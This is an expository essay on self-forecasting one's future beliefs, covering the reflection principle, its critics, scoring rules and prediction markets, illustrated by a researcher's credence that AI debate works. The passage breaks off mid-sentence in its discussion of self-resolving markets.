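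Van Fraassen defended the principle by showing how a bookmaker could take money from anyone who breaks it. Suppose the researcher thinks there's an even chance that she'll be 60% confident in the claim in a year, but that if she is, the claim will be 40% likely. The bookmaker pays her 40 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if the claim is true, and they agree to cancel the sale if she isn't at 60% at the end of the year. He also bets her ten cents, at even odds, that she won't be at 60%. She considers both deals fair. If she isn't at 60%, they cancel the sale and he wins ten cents. If she is, he loses ten cents on the side bet, but he sells the ticket back to her for 60 cents, which she now considers fair, and makes 20 cents on the ticket. He ends up ten cents ahead in both cases, whether or not the claim is true.

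Eleven years later, in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, van Fraassen (1995) no longer wanted to rely on bets. He imagines a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain on the evening news and has a manual for revising the forecast overnight. Someone studies the manual and finds that it will lower the figure to below 20% by morning, whatever data come in overnight. A viewer who must decide in the evening whether to take an umbrella wants the best available estimate of the morning forecast, and the forecaster's own procedures guarantee that the evening figure is not that estimate. Van Fraassen thinks no forecaster with professional integrity could discover this and keep forecasting the same way.

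For people with vague opinions, van Fraassen requires only that their present opinion lie within the range of opinions they think they might come to hold. A researcher who can barely tell 40% from 50% may find this version easier to apply. It would still rule out giving a claim 40% today while expecting to give it between 50% and 70% in a year whatever happens.

### When the later self knows less or reasons worse

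Critics of the principle looked for cases where a person should not defer to her later self. David Christensen (1991) imagined a drug that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who is certain this morning that she will take it tonight still has no reason to believe she can fly. William Talbott (1991) imagined a person eating spaghetti for dinner who will later forget that evening and remember only that she has spaghetti about one night in ten. She can predict that her credence that she ate spaghetti on that date will fall to 10%, but she should not lower it while she is eating.

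Forgetting is the more realistic problem in conceptual research. The researcher may spend a week working out why an objection to debate fails, and a year later remember only that there was an objection. Her credence would then be lower than her evidence ever justified. Unless her notes let her recover the reasoning, she will no longer know everything she knows now.

Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, proves that the reflection principle holds for an idealized person who is certain that she will respond correctly to her evidence and that the evidence will be true. Few people are certain of that, so Briggs also gives a corrected rule:

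P(claim, given that I will be at r) = r − expected distortion

The expected distortion is the amount by which she expects r to exceed what her evidence will then support. With the drug, it accounts for the whole rise in her confidence, so the forecast shouldn't affect what she thinks now.

Briggs works through an example from Patrick Maher. You are 90% sure that Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed. He is so persuasive that if he tells you it landed heads, you will become certain of it, even if he is guessing. Before he speaks, you should think that heads would be only 95% likely if he said heads, because there is a 90% chance that he knows and a 5% chance that he guesses correctly. You can therefore expect his answer to leave you five points too confident.

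The averaging rule holds in this example even though the reflection principle fails. Persi is as likely to announce tails as heads, so your expected later credence in heads is 50%, the same as today. You know that you will be overconfident, but not in which direction. A self-forecast can therefore have the right average even if the forecaster shouldn't trust her later self. She may expect to overreact to whatever she reads, so her forecast will cover a wider range of credences than the evidence will justify.

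Briggs thinks people should obey the principle in one supposed counterexample to it. A scientist at a small-town university has what looks like strong evidence for a ground-breaking hypothesis, but she knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and for good reasons. Briggs concludes that she should lower her credence now rather than wait for the contrary evidence, because she expects that evidence to be sound and expects to respond to it correctly. The same applies to an alignment researcher who finds an exciting new argument for debate every year and has good reasons to give it up a few months later.

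The betting argument doesn't justify the unqualified principle, because the bookmaker's scheme works equally well against someone who is about to take the drug and sensibly refuses to believe that she can fly. Briggs explains this by distinguishing incoherence, such as believing both that it is raining and that it isn't, from self-doubt, such as believing that one holds two contradictory beliefs like these. The contradictory beliefs can't both be true, but the belief that one holds them can be. According to Briggs, the bets against a person who breaks the reflection principle expose only self-doubt, which is sometimes justified. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) goes further, arguing that the scheme guarantees a loss only on dubious assumptions of infallibility. Without those assumptions, someone who breaks the principle can't be guaranteed to lose as long as she obeys the laws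 of probability and updates on her evidence in the standard way.

Carlsmith thinks how far to trust one's later self is a judgment call. A person with a phobia of flying knows that she will think a crash much more likely once she is on the plane, but she shouldn't raise her estimate at home. On the future of AI, though, he usually sides with his later self, who will have much more data. He also gives weight to first-hand experience. A journalist may have the accurate casualty count, but Carlsmith trusts the soldier on the ground to know what a casualty means. He wants this trust to apply whether the later self is more frightened or calmer. A person who would defer to a more frightened later self but dismiss a calmer one as biased isn't treating her later views as evidence.

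Carlsmith used this approach to find a mistake in his own work. In 2021 he estimated a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that people would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then. These figures implied about a 92% chance of avoiding catastrophe if such systems were built. But when he imagined facing a machine that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be far more frightened than those odds would suggest. He soon more than doubled his 5% estimate. He isn't sure whether he had received enough new evidence to justify the change, and thinks he may simply have been wrong before.

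### Joining a group whose members agree

Suppose the researcher expects to be at 60% because she is about to join a group whose members all think the debate claim is probably true. In a year she will know more, but she will also have spent that year among people who agree with one another.

An agnostic student is considering a doctorate at William James University, which Briggs invented for cases like this. Every professor there holds that people may choose what to believe, and she thinks that if she goes she will very probably come to believe in God. She should ignore this prediction if the university would ruin her standards of reasoning, but if it would teach her to notice good evidence she has been missing, she should treat the prediction as a reason to believe now. If it would do some of each, giving her real evidence and leading her to overvalue it, she should move part of the way toward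 belief.

Averaged over all the credences the researcher might end up with, Briggs's rule implies that her present credence should equal her expected later credence minus her expected distortion. If she expects to reach 60% but stays at 40%, she is committed to expecting 20 points of distortion. If she thinks the group will mislead her by only 10 points, she should be at 50% now.

She can check her estimate by imagining that she joined a different group. Dorst describes the philosopher G. A. Cohen choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate school in 1961. Most students at Oxford accepted the distinction between statements that are true by their meaning alone and those that are true because of how the world is, while most at Harvard rejected it. Cohen had no opinion on this, but he could predict which opinion he would form at each university. His choice of Oxford was no evidence about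 who was right.

Suppose the researcher also has an offer from a group of skeptics, and expects that a year with them would leave her at 25%. Which offer she accepts doesn't affect whether debate works. If she responded correctly to what each group told her, and allowed for hearing mostly one side, she would expect to end up with the same credence on average at either. So the distortions she expects from the two groups must differ by 35 points. If 40% is right today, the first group would push her 20 points too high and the skeptics 15 points too low.

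Part of the rise may already be justified. The group's members have worked on debate for years and think it will succeed, and their opinion was evidence before she applied for the job. If she has ignored it until now, she can take it into account today. People who doubt debate tend not to join such groups, so she might decide that the members' opinion justifies only a five-point increase, and move to 45%. Her forecast should still average 60%, because it predicts what she will actually believe. She can add a note that she regards the other 15 points as bias. She needs to write the note before she starts the job, because in a year she will probably disagree with it.

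Van Fraassen would object to this calculation. He imagines a scientist whose team has discovered that a dietary deficiency causes people to believe in materialism, the view that everything is physical. The scientist isn't a materialist, but he learns that his diet will have this deficiency for the next five years. Van Fraassen thinks that asking the scientist how he will manage his opinions is quite unlike asking him whether his hair will turn gray. The scientist should answer that, now that he knows about the deficiency's effect, he will take care to change his mind only for good reasons. Similarly, people who predict rain from the pain of their chilblains wait for more pain before predicting rain when their chilblains get worse. If the deficiency were so strong that the scientist could no longer correct for it, van Fraassen would no longer count what the scientist said as his considered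 opinion, and the principle wouldn't apply.

This is good advice for the researcher, and having written a forecast may help her follow it, but it is too hopeful as a prediction of what she will do. Dorst cites psychological studies in which people interpreted evidence in line with their existing views even when they knew about this tendency. A friendly group's influence is also harder to notice than a sudden inclination towards materialism. Her colleagues will give her arguments, many of them good, and she will hear fewer of the replies to them.

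### When it is unclear what the evidence supports

Dorst argues that a person can expect her credence to move in one direction even though she will reason perfectly well. This can happen when her evidence is ambiguous, meaning that a rational person should be unsure what it supports.

Dorst's main example is a word puzzle. A player called Haley sees a string of letters with gaps and has seven seconds to judge whether it can be completed to make an English word. A fair coin toss decided whether it can (heads means yes), so she starts out 50% confident that there is a word. Dorst supposes that when there is a word, she finds it half the time.

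| What happens | Chance | Rational credence that there is a word: standard account | Rational credence that there is a word: Dorst's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no word | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| There is a word and she misses it | 25% | 33% | 67% |
| There is a word and she finds it | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Weighted average | | 50% | 58% |

On the standard account, when Haley finds no word, she learns only that she found none. Her credence should fall to a third whether or not a word exists, and the average over all three cases is 50%, as conservation of expected evidence requires. Dorst thinks this leaves out the familiar experience of missing a word like "heart", then hearing it and feeling that you should have seen it, because the string contained hints and you know the word. On his account, Haley should respond to such hints, although she can't tell for certain whether she has had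 one. If she has missed a word, the rational credence is two thirds, but for all she knows the rational credence is one third.

This response is as accurate as the standard one when there is no word or she finds one, and more accurate when she misses one. Haley should prefer it, even though she can expect it to raise her credence by eight points. She can expect this rise because finding a word would settle the question, but she can't prove in seven seconds that there isn't one.

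Dorst tested the idea by giving people four tasks each. Some participants got completable strings when a coin landed heads, and others when it landed tails. Afterwards the first group on average put the chance of heads at 57.7%, and the second at 36.3%. Other participants drew marbles from urns, which sometimes gave weak evidence but left little doubt about how to interpret it. Their estimates also diverged, but much less. The experiment shows that Dorst could predict how the participants' views would move but, as he acknowledges, not that they could have predicted it themselves.

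An expected rise of eight points on each puzzle can produce a much larger change on a question about many puzzles. If Haley solves many puzzles with independent coins, her average credence in heads will settle at about 58%, and she will become very confident that more than half the coins landed heads. Her credence in that claim started at about 50%, and she could have predicted the rise. Another player, Thomas, who gets completable strings when the coin lands tails, will become just as confident of the opposite. Dorst suggests that political views can diverge in the same way, because living among people with one outlook makes a person better at recognizing the evidence for it.

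Dorst's theorems depend on how he defines rationality. He counts an update as rational if the person expects it to make her more accurate and to improve her decisions, so that she would willingly let her later self decide for her. He proves that if rational people could always be sure which credence was rational, every such update would obey the reflection principle, so exceptions require ambiguity. To get from the small expected rise to confident polarization, he also has to weaken the definition. Haley forgets each string once she has judged it, and the weaker definition requires her to expect greater accuracy only about the question she cares about, which is how the searches went and how the coins landed.

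Dorst acknowledges an obvious objection to the weakened definition, which is that at the start Haley wouldn't trust the person she is going to become. Suppose she is 90% sure of ending up 90% confident that most of the coins landed heads. If she trusted that later self, she would already have to be at least 81% confident, but she is at 50%. Each step seems to her an improvement when she takes it, but when she considers the whole series at the start, it seems a mistake. Dorst concedes that a reader could reasonably accept the small expected rise as rational and reject the predictable polarization.

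Writing credences down raises another difficulty. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, examine people who are uncertain of their own credences. If such people are known to act reliably on their credences, their actions reveal what those credences are. In two of the paper's three betting scenarios, they must then either correct their breaches of the reflection principle or face a sure loss. Similarly, if Haley trusted the number she wrote, she could infer from seeing 67% that the string had given her a hint, and therefore that there was a word. The ambiguity persists only if the number is no more than a rough guide to what her evidence supports, as the researcher's usually is.

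Dorst gives searching for a proof as an example of this kind of search. If the researcher finds a proof that debate works under certain rules, she knows what to think, but if she finds none after a month, she has to guess whether she has missed one. Looking only for proofs in favor may therefore raise her credence that debate works, on average, even if she interprets each result as well as anyone could. She can reduce the effect by searching equally hard for counterexamples, or by comparing individual findings with someone who has. Dorst thinks such comparisons would reduce the disagreement between Haley and Thomas without removing it, though comparing findings takes patience and a good memory.

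Das's *The Value of Biased Information* describes inquiries that are certain to raise a person's credence in a claim. In one example, a woman is 99% confident that a wall is both red and made of sandalwood. She gives a 0.5% chance to white sandalwood under a red light, and the same chance to red ordinary wood sprinkled with sandalwood perfume. She then looks at the wall and smells it. If it is red sandalwood, she becomes certain of that. If it is white, she still learns by smell that it is sandalwood, which rules out ordinary wood and takes her to about 99.5%. She learns nothing about its color but can't tell, because it looks red. The perfumed wall would also take her to about 99.5%, so her credence rises in every case.

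The example assumes that the senses can provide evidence about the world itself, and that people should update in the standard way. Das argues that if both assumptions hold, it can be rational to turn down free evidence. Whether or not one accepts them, a researcher who checks a proof only for the kinds of error she is good at noticing may be in a similar position. The check shouldn't raise her confidence if it would reassure her even when the proof was wrong.

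### Thinking that is not finished

A conceptual researcher often changes her mind simply because she has worked something out. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this, because it requires a person to be certain of every truth of logic and mathematics and to see at once everything that follows from what she knows. For example, if the guarantee for debate extends to unstable arguments under some stated assumptions, that follows from definitions she could write down today, so according to the theory she should already be certain of it. In reality she has logical uncertainty about it, which only thinking can reduce.

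The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped to found the theory, recognized the problem. The theory would require a person betting on a remote digit of pi to calculate it first, even if the calculation cost more than she could win. In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed relaxing the rules so that a person could be uncertain of a logical truth until she had worked out that it was true. The statistician I. J. Good wrote about probabilities that change through thinking alone, which he called "evolving" and later "dynamic". In computer chess, one of his main examples, the position already determines the result of perfect play, but a program's estimate of its chances changes as it searches further ahead.

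The researcher could apply conservation of expected evidence to her own thinking by treating "I find a flaw in this argument by Friday" as a piece of evidence. She could then average the credences she would have if it happened and if it didn't, weighted by how likely each is. This often works, but only for outcomes she has thought of, and estimating how likely they are takes more thinking, which she hasn't finished either.

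Carlsmith illustrates the problem by imagining that someone asks you for the probability that the next president will be a potato. You say one in 10⁵⁰, and a moment later change it to one in 10⁴⁰. If the first figure had been your real credence, you should have been virtually certain that you would never go as high as the second. Carlsmith thinks it is a mistake to imagine that you had a complete probability distribution over your own next thoughts. He also mentions Katja Grace's suggestion that people can hold only part of their evidence in mind at once, so their estimates vary with the part they are considering.

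*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors, derives a form of the averaging rule for a reasoner with limited time to think. The paper describes a market in mathematical claims. Each day the market sets prices between zero and one, which serve as its credences, while a separate process slowly proves theorems. The traders are computer programs that look for patterns in the prices, each with limited computing time per day. The market is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The paper gives an algorithm for setting prices that meets this standard.

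"Logical Induction" proves that a logical inductor's present estimates match its expected future estimates in the limit. Suppose there were an endless series of claims, one for each day, and the inductor's market always priced each claim at least five points below its own estimate of the claim's price a year later. A trader could buy each claim, sell a contract on its later price, and collect the difference when the year was up. By repeating this forever, the trader would make unlimited profits, which the definition of a logical inductor rules out. The gap must therefore shrink towards zero as the series goes on.

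The theorem holds only in the limit, so it guarantees nothing about any particular date. The market's prices could be poor forecasts of its later prices for the first million days without contradicting the theorem. The researcher is forecasting her view of one claim over one year, and she is not a logical inductor. Even the paper's algorithm is far too slow to use. The theorem shows that a reasoner who hasn't worked out all the consequences of what she knows can still come to trust her own later thinking, but it doesn't show that the researcher is irrational if she finds a 20-point gap this year between her credence and her forecast.

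The theorem suggests which gaps a person should be able to avoid, because a trader can profit only from patterns that it has the computing time to find. Zollman and Dorst make a similar point about bookmakers. If a person can't solve certain very hard problems, losing money to a bookmaker who can solve them isn't evidence that she is irrational. A researcher whose enthusiasm rises every spring and falls every autumn could easily find the pattern in her notes, and she should correct for it. But if her credence will rise because of a proof that will take her eight months to find, she can't be expected to allow for it today.

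Unfinished reasoning could also explain the earlier case in which some promising drafts raised her forecast's average to 46% while she still wrote 40%. She may not have worked out how much the drafts mattered until filling in the forecast made her do a little of that thinking. Once she has seen the gap, unfinished reasoning doesn't justify keeping it, so she can move to 46% as a provisional estimate and keep working.

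A researcher may not be able to name what changed her mind. In *Radical Probabilism* (2020), Demski defends a view associated with the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, that a change of credence can be rational even if the person hasn't learned any particular statement for certain. The standard betting argument for updating assumes that she can list in advance everything she might learn and what she would conclude from it. After a month of reflection, she may have changed her mind without learning anything that could go on such a list. On Demski's view, she could reasonably expect a change and give "more thought" as its only cause.

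### Predicting a discovery without making it

The argument for moving now also assumes that she can predict her later credence at all. Karl Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) gives a reason to doubt this. In the preface, he argued that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge by rational or scientific methods, because anyone who could state today what people will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. Similarly, if the researcher could write down the argument that will convince her next October, it would convince her now.

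Popper's argument applies only to predicting the content of a discovery. The researcher can still estimate how likely she is to meet a persuasive argument and how much it would change her credence, as an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down without knowing which. She can look at how much her credence in similar claims has changed in past years and how many people are working on the question. Her forecast that left 10% for causes she couldn't name was an estimate of this kind. It may be poor, because an important theorem might appear once in ten years and her records might cover only three.

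If she doesn't know what the argument will be, she will usually have little idea which way it will move her view on balance, so this should widen her forecast without shifting its average. When she has a clear sense of the direction, she should ask where that sense comes from, because she may already have part of the argument.

### Finding the cause

If her forecast still doesn't average out to her present credence, what she should do depends on the cause.

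| Why she expects to move | How she can recognize it | What she should do |
|---|---|---|
| Her present credence is wrong | She already has the information that will move her, and agrees with the later credence when she considers it | Move now |
| She expects bias or forgetting | She would move the same way if the claim were false, or the opposite way in different company | Keep her credence, forecast the change anyway, and note how much of it she attributes to bias |
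| The evidence is ambiguous | Success in her search would be obvious, but failure would be hard to interpret | Keep her credence, and search equally hard for evidence on the other side |
| Her reasoning is unfinished | Her estimate keeps changing as she works through arguments she already has | Adopt her best guess of where it will end up, and keep thinking |

Bias and unfinished reasoning are especially hard to tell apart because both will feel like being persuaded by good arguments. The imaginary second job offer can help. If she expects her view to change because she hasn't finished thinking, she should expect to reach about the same view whichever group she joins.

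## How such a forecast is recorded and scored

The researcher makes a self-forecast in two sittings, one today and one on the forecast's target date. She doesn't look at her numbers in between, so that the credence she reports at the second sitting is a fresh judgment. The evidence for the individual steps comes mostly from psychology, weather forecasting and prediction markets.

### The two sittings

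At the first sitting, the researcher writes down the claim, her credence in it, her probability distribution over her future credence, and her triggers with their probabilities. She also gives her reasons in a few sentences. If the mean of the distribution differs from her current credence, she notes how much of the difference she attributes to bias.

She copies the claim and the names of the triggers, without any numbers, onto a separate page so that she remembers which triggers to watch for during the year. She gives everything else to a colleague, or schedules it as an email to herself for a week after the date.

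When the date comes, she reads the claim and writes down her credence and her reasons as if for the first time. If the wording now seems ambiguous, she gives a credence for each reading, and her old reasons will later show which reading she had in mind. She also writes down what she thinks her credence was a year ago. She opens the old record only after writing all this down, and then compares the two.

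### Why memory is a poor substitute

People tend to remember their old beliefs as closer to their present ones than they were. Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, asked psychology students to rate their belief that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, from 1 (completely disbelieve) to 9 (completely believe). They invited back only those who had answered 1 to 3 or 7 to 9. Seven to eleven weeks later, 128 of these students read an article of nearly 2,000 words that presented the research from one side. The students rated their belief again, handed in the answer, and then received a second sheet asking them to circle the number they had chosen at the start of the semester.

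A second experiment, with 117 students and a gap of six to ten weeks, gave almost the same results. In the table, 1 is the most extreme answer on either side and higher numbers are more moderate.

| Article | Original belief | Belief after reading | Original belief as remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed the student's view, first experiment | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Supported the student's view, first experiment | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
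| Opposed the student's view, second experiment | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Supported the student's view, second experiment | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

In the first experiment, students who read an opposing article changed by 1.79 points on average but remembered changing by only 0.44. The way Wolfe and Williams chose the students explains part of this gap, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time. Even students whose article supported them remembered an answer about 0.4 points milder than their real one, but the error was three times as large among those who read an opposing article.

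Students who did better on comprehension tests on the article were no better at remembering their original belief. Wolfe and Williams think people reconstruct an earlier belief from whatever is on their mind now, perhaps assuming that it hasn't changed. They also describe a 1973 study by Goethals and Reckman, in which high school students discussed bussing for racial integration with others who shared their opinion. A confederate of the experimenters argued the opposite case and won many of them over. The opinions the students then remembered holding were closer to their new ones than to those they had first reported.

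Jarrett (2017), in *We're surprisingly unaware of when our own beliefs change*, cautions that the spanking result might not extend to deeply held beliefs. A researcher who has defended an estimate of 40% in print will probably remember it. For a claim she has thought about less, her memory could be as poor as the students'. If she moved from 40% to 60% but remembered only a quarter of the change, she would sincerely say she started at 55%.

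So she needs a written record, and hiding it from herself should usually work, because after a year she won't be able to reproduce it from memory. If she read it before answering again, she would know exactly which number would give her a good score. The spanking experiments didn't test whether seeing an old answer pulls the new one towards it. But the organizers of Van Nostrand's 2019 trial worried about a similar effect, and removed other people's predictions from the notes she read before reaching her conclusions.

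### Asking twice

The credence she writes at the second sitting will contain some noise. She can measure it by answering again two or three days later, before she opens the record. If she has learned nothing relevant in between, any difference between the two answers is noise.

Because both answers are noisy, the squared difference between them averages twice the variance of either one. She can therefore estimate the variance of her noise by averaging the squared differences across her claims and halving the result. If her two answers on five claims differ by 0, 5, 5, 5 and 10 points, the squares average 35, so the variance is 17.5 and the standard deviation is about four points.

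She can then subtract the noise from her revisions over the year. If her squared revisions average 250 squared percentage points and her squared differences over a few days average 50, that leaves 200 for real changes of mind, which equals the movement of 0.02 she forecast for debate. She will underestimate the noise if she remembers her first answers, so it helps to assess many claims in one sitting and shuffle them the second time.

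*Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, the report on the 2019 trial, describes a check of this kind. Van Nostrand judged eight claims about the industrial revolution, then chose two at random and researched each for three more hours. She left the other six for a week, then reread her notes and judged the claims again. According to the report, her judgments were highly consistent. Because she had her notes, the check mainly shows that she turned the same notes into similar numbers. She might have been less consistent without them.

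### Scoring the distribution

A scoring rule converts a forecast and a result into a number, and some simple rules reward dishonesty. *Ensemble Verification II* (Leutbecher, 2016), a lecture on checking weather forecasts, gives the example of an event with a 40% chance of happening. The score is the distance between the forecast and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who honestly says 40% has a 40% chance of missing by 0.6 and a 60% chance of missing by 0.4, so her expected score is 0.48. She can improve it to 0.40 by saying 0% instead. Squaring the distance, which gives the Brier score, removes the incentive to be dishonest, because the honest forecast then has an expected score of 0.24 and the forecast of 0% still has 0.40.

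A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes, and strictly proper if every other report gives her a worse one. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, point out that strictly proper rules encourage forecasters to be careful as well as honest.

For a self-forecast, she needs a rule that can score a distribution over many possible credences. The continuous ranked probability score does this, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) lists it as strictly proper. In the form where lower is better, it is:

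score = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here y is the credence she reports on the date, X and X′ are two independent random draws from her forecast, and E stands for the average. The first term is the average distance between her forecast and the result. The second is a credit for admitting uncertainty. Without it, she would do best by putting all her probability on a single number.

Suppose she ends the year at 60%. Her forecast gave a 25% chance of ending at 20%, which is 40 points away, a 50% chance of ending at 40%, which is 20 points away, and a 25% chance of ending at 60%. The average distance, weighted by those chances, is 20 points. Two random draws from her forecast are 15 points apart on average. Subtracting half of that, 7.5, from 20 gives a score of 12.5. She gets the same score if she ends at 20%. If she stays at 40%, the average distance is 10 points and she scores 2.5.

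If her distribution is right, she has an even chance of each score, and her expected score is 7.5. The table compares her forecast with three others she might have written with the same beliefs.

| What she writes for 20%, 40% and 60% | Score if she ends at 20% or 60% | Score if she stays at 40% | Average if 25%, 50% and 25% is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 12.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 16.4 | 0.4 | 8.4 |
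| One third on each | 11.1 | 4.4 | 7.8 |
| No change (100% on 40%) | 20 | 0 | 10 |

Her score is worse on average if she reports more or less certainty than she has. The baseline is a no-change forecast, which predicts that her credence will be exactly what it is today. It averages 10 in the same conditions, but it beats her forecast in every year when she stays at 40%. Over many forecasts like this one, hers does better only if she moves by 20 points in more than a quarter of them. Someone who forecasts no change and never changes scores a perfect 0, whether she judged the evidence well or ignored it.

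A distribution also avoids a problem with forecasting a single number. In the skewed forecast from earlier, she gave two chances in three to 30% and one in three to 60%, which average 40%. If she could write only one number and her score was its distance from the result, she would do better to write 30% than 40%, because she would expect to miss by 10 points instead of 13.3. Writing the whole distribution lowers her expected score to 6.7 and still shows her average.

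If her view of debate hasn't changed but she happens to write 45%, her forecast and the no-change forecast both score 5, so five points of noise are enough to erase the baseline's advantage. She is forecasting the number she will write, so her distribution should be wide enough to allow for this noise. The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, depends only on the probability she gave to what happened. She gave no probability to writing 45%, so under that rule her score would be infinitely bad.

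### Scoring the triggers

One of the two forecasts in a trigger is the probability that the event will occur by the date. This is an ordinary event forecast, so she can score it with the Brier score. If she gave a 15% chance that someone would publish a proof for unstable arguments, she scores about 0.02 if nobody does and about 0.72 if somebody does.

The other is the credence she expects to hold if the event occurs. When it occurs, she should write down her new credence within a few days, before other news affects it and without looking at the record. If she expected to be at 60% and is at 50%, she has missed by 10 points. If both of her triggers occur, neither of her numbers applies, unless she also wrote down a credence for the combination.

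When a trigger never occurs, she leaves this second forecast unscored, because nobody can observe what she would have thought. Imagining how much the proof would convince her would only repeat the guess she made at the start, and would probably understate the proof's effect. Aina, Amelio and Bruett (2024) found experimentally that people treat hypothetical evidence as less informative than they should. She also imagined the evidence when she wrote her triggers, so a real proof might well take her past 60%.

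Leaving a forecast unscored when its trigger doesn't occur gives her no reason to be dishonest. Her forecast affects her score only if the trigger occurs, so she does best by writing what she would expect in that case. However, she could fill her record with dramatic triggers that will never occur, which would leave her forecasts untested. Scoring the probabilities she gives to the triggers discourages this a little, since she receives a penalty of 0.06 each time she gives 25% to one that doesn't occur.

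### Letting someone else judge

All these scores except those for the triggers' probabilities depend on a number only she can supply. A strictly proper rule gives her a reason to forecast honestly what she will report, but it doesn't give her a reason to report her actual view. Suppose she is really at 60% at the end of the year. Her penalty is 12.5 if she says so, 7.5 if she writes 50%, and 2.5 if she writes 40%. She will be less tempted to misreport if she has forgotten her forecast, but she can remove the temptation only by letting someone else settle the question.

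A mentor could estimate the researcher's credence after she explains, without giving a number, what she now thinks about debate. The estimate would be noisy, though averaging the estimates of a panel of colleagues could remove some of the noise. Alternatively, she could forecast the panel's own reported credence in the claim. She would then have no control over the result, but she could score well by tracking which views are in fashion.

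A mentor might also forecast how the researcher's view will change. In *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, Agranov and Detkova (2026) used an online experiment with 603 participants in the United States to test how well people predict changes in other people's beliefs. The experiment used factual statements, such as the claim that rhino horn is made of the same protein as hair and nails. Some participants saw another person's credence in a statement and a hint the person had received about whether it was true. They knew the hint had a 65% or a 90% chance of being right, and they had to predict the person's new credence.

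The predictors got the direction of the change right but underestimated its size, even though people changed their credences less than the evidence warranted. For every 10 points by which the ideal new credence rose from one case to another, the credences people reported rose by 5.9 points and the predictions rose by only 3.9.

Another group predicted the average new credence of several people without seeing their hints. When a participant's own credence was within five points of theirs, she expected the hints to make little or no difference on average, as conservation of expected evidence requires. When she disagreed with them, she expected the hints to move them toward her own view. This is reasonable, because anyone who thinks a statement is true should expect evidence to support it. But it means that a mentor who believes in debate will forecast a rise in the researcher's credence, and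 a skeptical mentor will forecast a fall.

The participants also expected accurate hints to bring people's views only slightly closer together than less accurate hints would, except when the initial disagreement was large. A mentor with the same habit would expect a decisive theorem to move the researcher barely more than a suggestive experiment. But Agranov and Detkova studied hints of known accuracy about simple facts, whereas an argument about debate has no stated chance of being right.

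### Outside forecasters

The outsiders who beat Van Nostrand's own distributions in the 2019 trial were nineteen people recruited mostly through a mailing list for forecasting experiments. They used a platform called Foretold to predict what she would conclude about each of ten claims after researching it for about 45 minutes. She had six hours, enough for eight of the claims, which the organizers picked at random. The forecasters didn't know which claims she would judge, so they had reason to take all ten seriously. When she had finished, she saw their predictions and was free to change her conclusions, but she changed none. The organizers later repeated the exercise with paid crowdworkers.

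The organizers used a version of the logarithmic score, on which zero is perfect and lower numbers are worse. The pooled predictions of the first group scored −0.5, roughly the score for giving 70% to something that then happens. Van Nostrand's own initial distributions scored about −4, roughly the score for giving it 5%. The crowdworkers scored about as badly as Van Nostrand.

The trial does not show that outsiders can predict a researcher's views better than she can. The forecasters had a few weeks, while Van Nostrand had three minutes per claim, and they could see her initial distributions. In those distributions, she was also predicting her views after ten hours of research, much more than she did on any claim. She read the forecasters' comments as part of her research, so the forecasters may have influenced the conclusions they were predicting. *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*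 calls the trial an exploration because the organizers made several decisions along the way, such as adding the crowdworkers.

Most of the improvement came from the first two predictions on each claim. One explanation suggested in the report is that averaging a few people's distributions widened the forecast. If so, Van Nostrand's main mistake was being too sure where she would end up, and she could have corrected much of it alone by writing wider distributions. That would also have been cheaper, since the group's predictions cost an estimated 20% more per claim than asking her directly.

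A researcher working alone could also use random selection. She might write self-forecasts on 30 claims and then, when the date came, pick ten at random to reconsider thoroughly. She would have to take all 30 forecasts seriously because she wouldn't know in advance which ten would be picked. This would save her from spending a week on every claim.

Outsiders did worse at predicting what people would do. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied 6,150 questions that 1,660 people had asked about their own futures on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. A typical question was whether the person would finish a thesis draft by Friday. The final prices implied that 49.4% of the answers would be yes, but only 45.0% were. For questions about outside events, the gap was less than one percentage point. Traders who had interacted with the person before were no better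 than strangers at picking the right side.

The correction came late. The people themselves supplied 38% of the price movement towards the eventual outcome through their own trades, compared with 9% for people who had posted questions about outside events. Chen and colleagues conclude that the person has information the crowd lacks. On the debate claim, outsiders would be at less of a disadvantage because they could read the same papers as the researcher, but they would still have to guess which arguments she will find convincing.

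### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a way to pay forecasters when nobody will ever learn the answer. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, combines them with what she knows privately, reports a probability and leaves. After each report there is a small fixed chance that the market closes. The last report then takes the place of the answer, and each earlier forecaster receives a payment for how far she improved on the forecast before hers. If the last report is r, hers is q and the one before hers is p, she receives:

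r × log(q/p) + (1 − r) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Suppose the forecast for the debate claim is 40% and the researcher raises it to 50%. With natural logarithms, she gains 0.061 if the last report is 60% and loses 0.020 if it is 40%.

The forecaster does best by reporting what she expects the last report to be. If she is honest, and the last forecaster takes her report into account along with everyone else's, that expectation equals her own credence, by conservation of expected evidence, so she does best by reporting her credence. However, she earns more by agreeing with a confident last forecaster than with an uncertain one, so she might exaggerate to push later forecasters towards certainty. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that exaggeration stops paying once enough people with independent information report after her, because their information outweighs her influence. The last few forecasters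 don't have enough people after them, so they receive a flat fee.

The proof assumes that:

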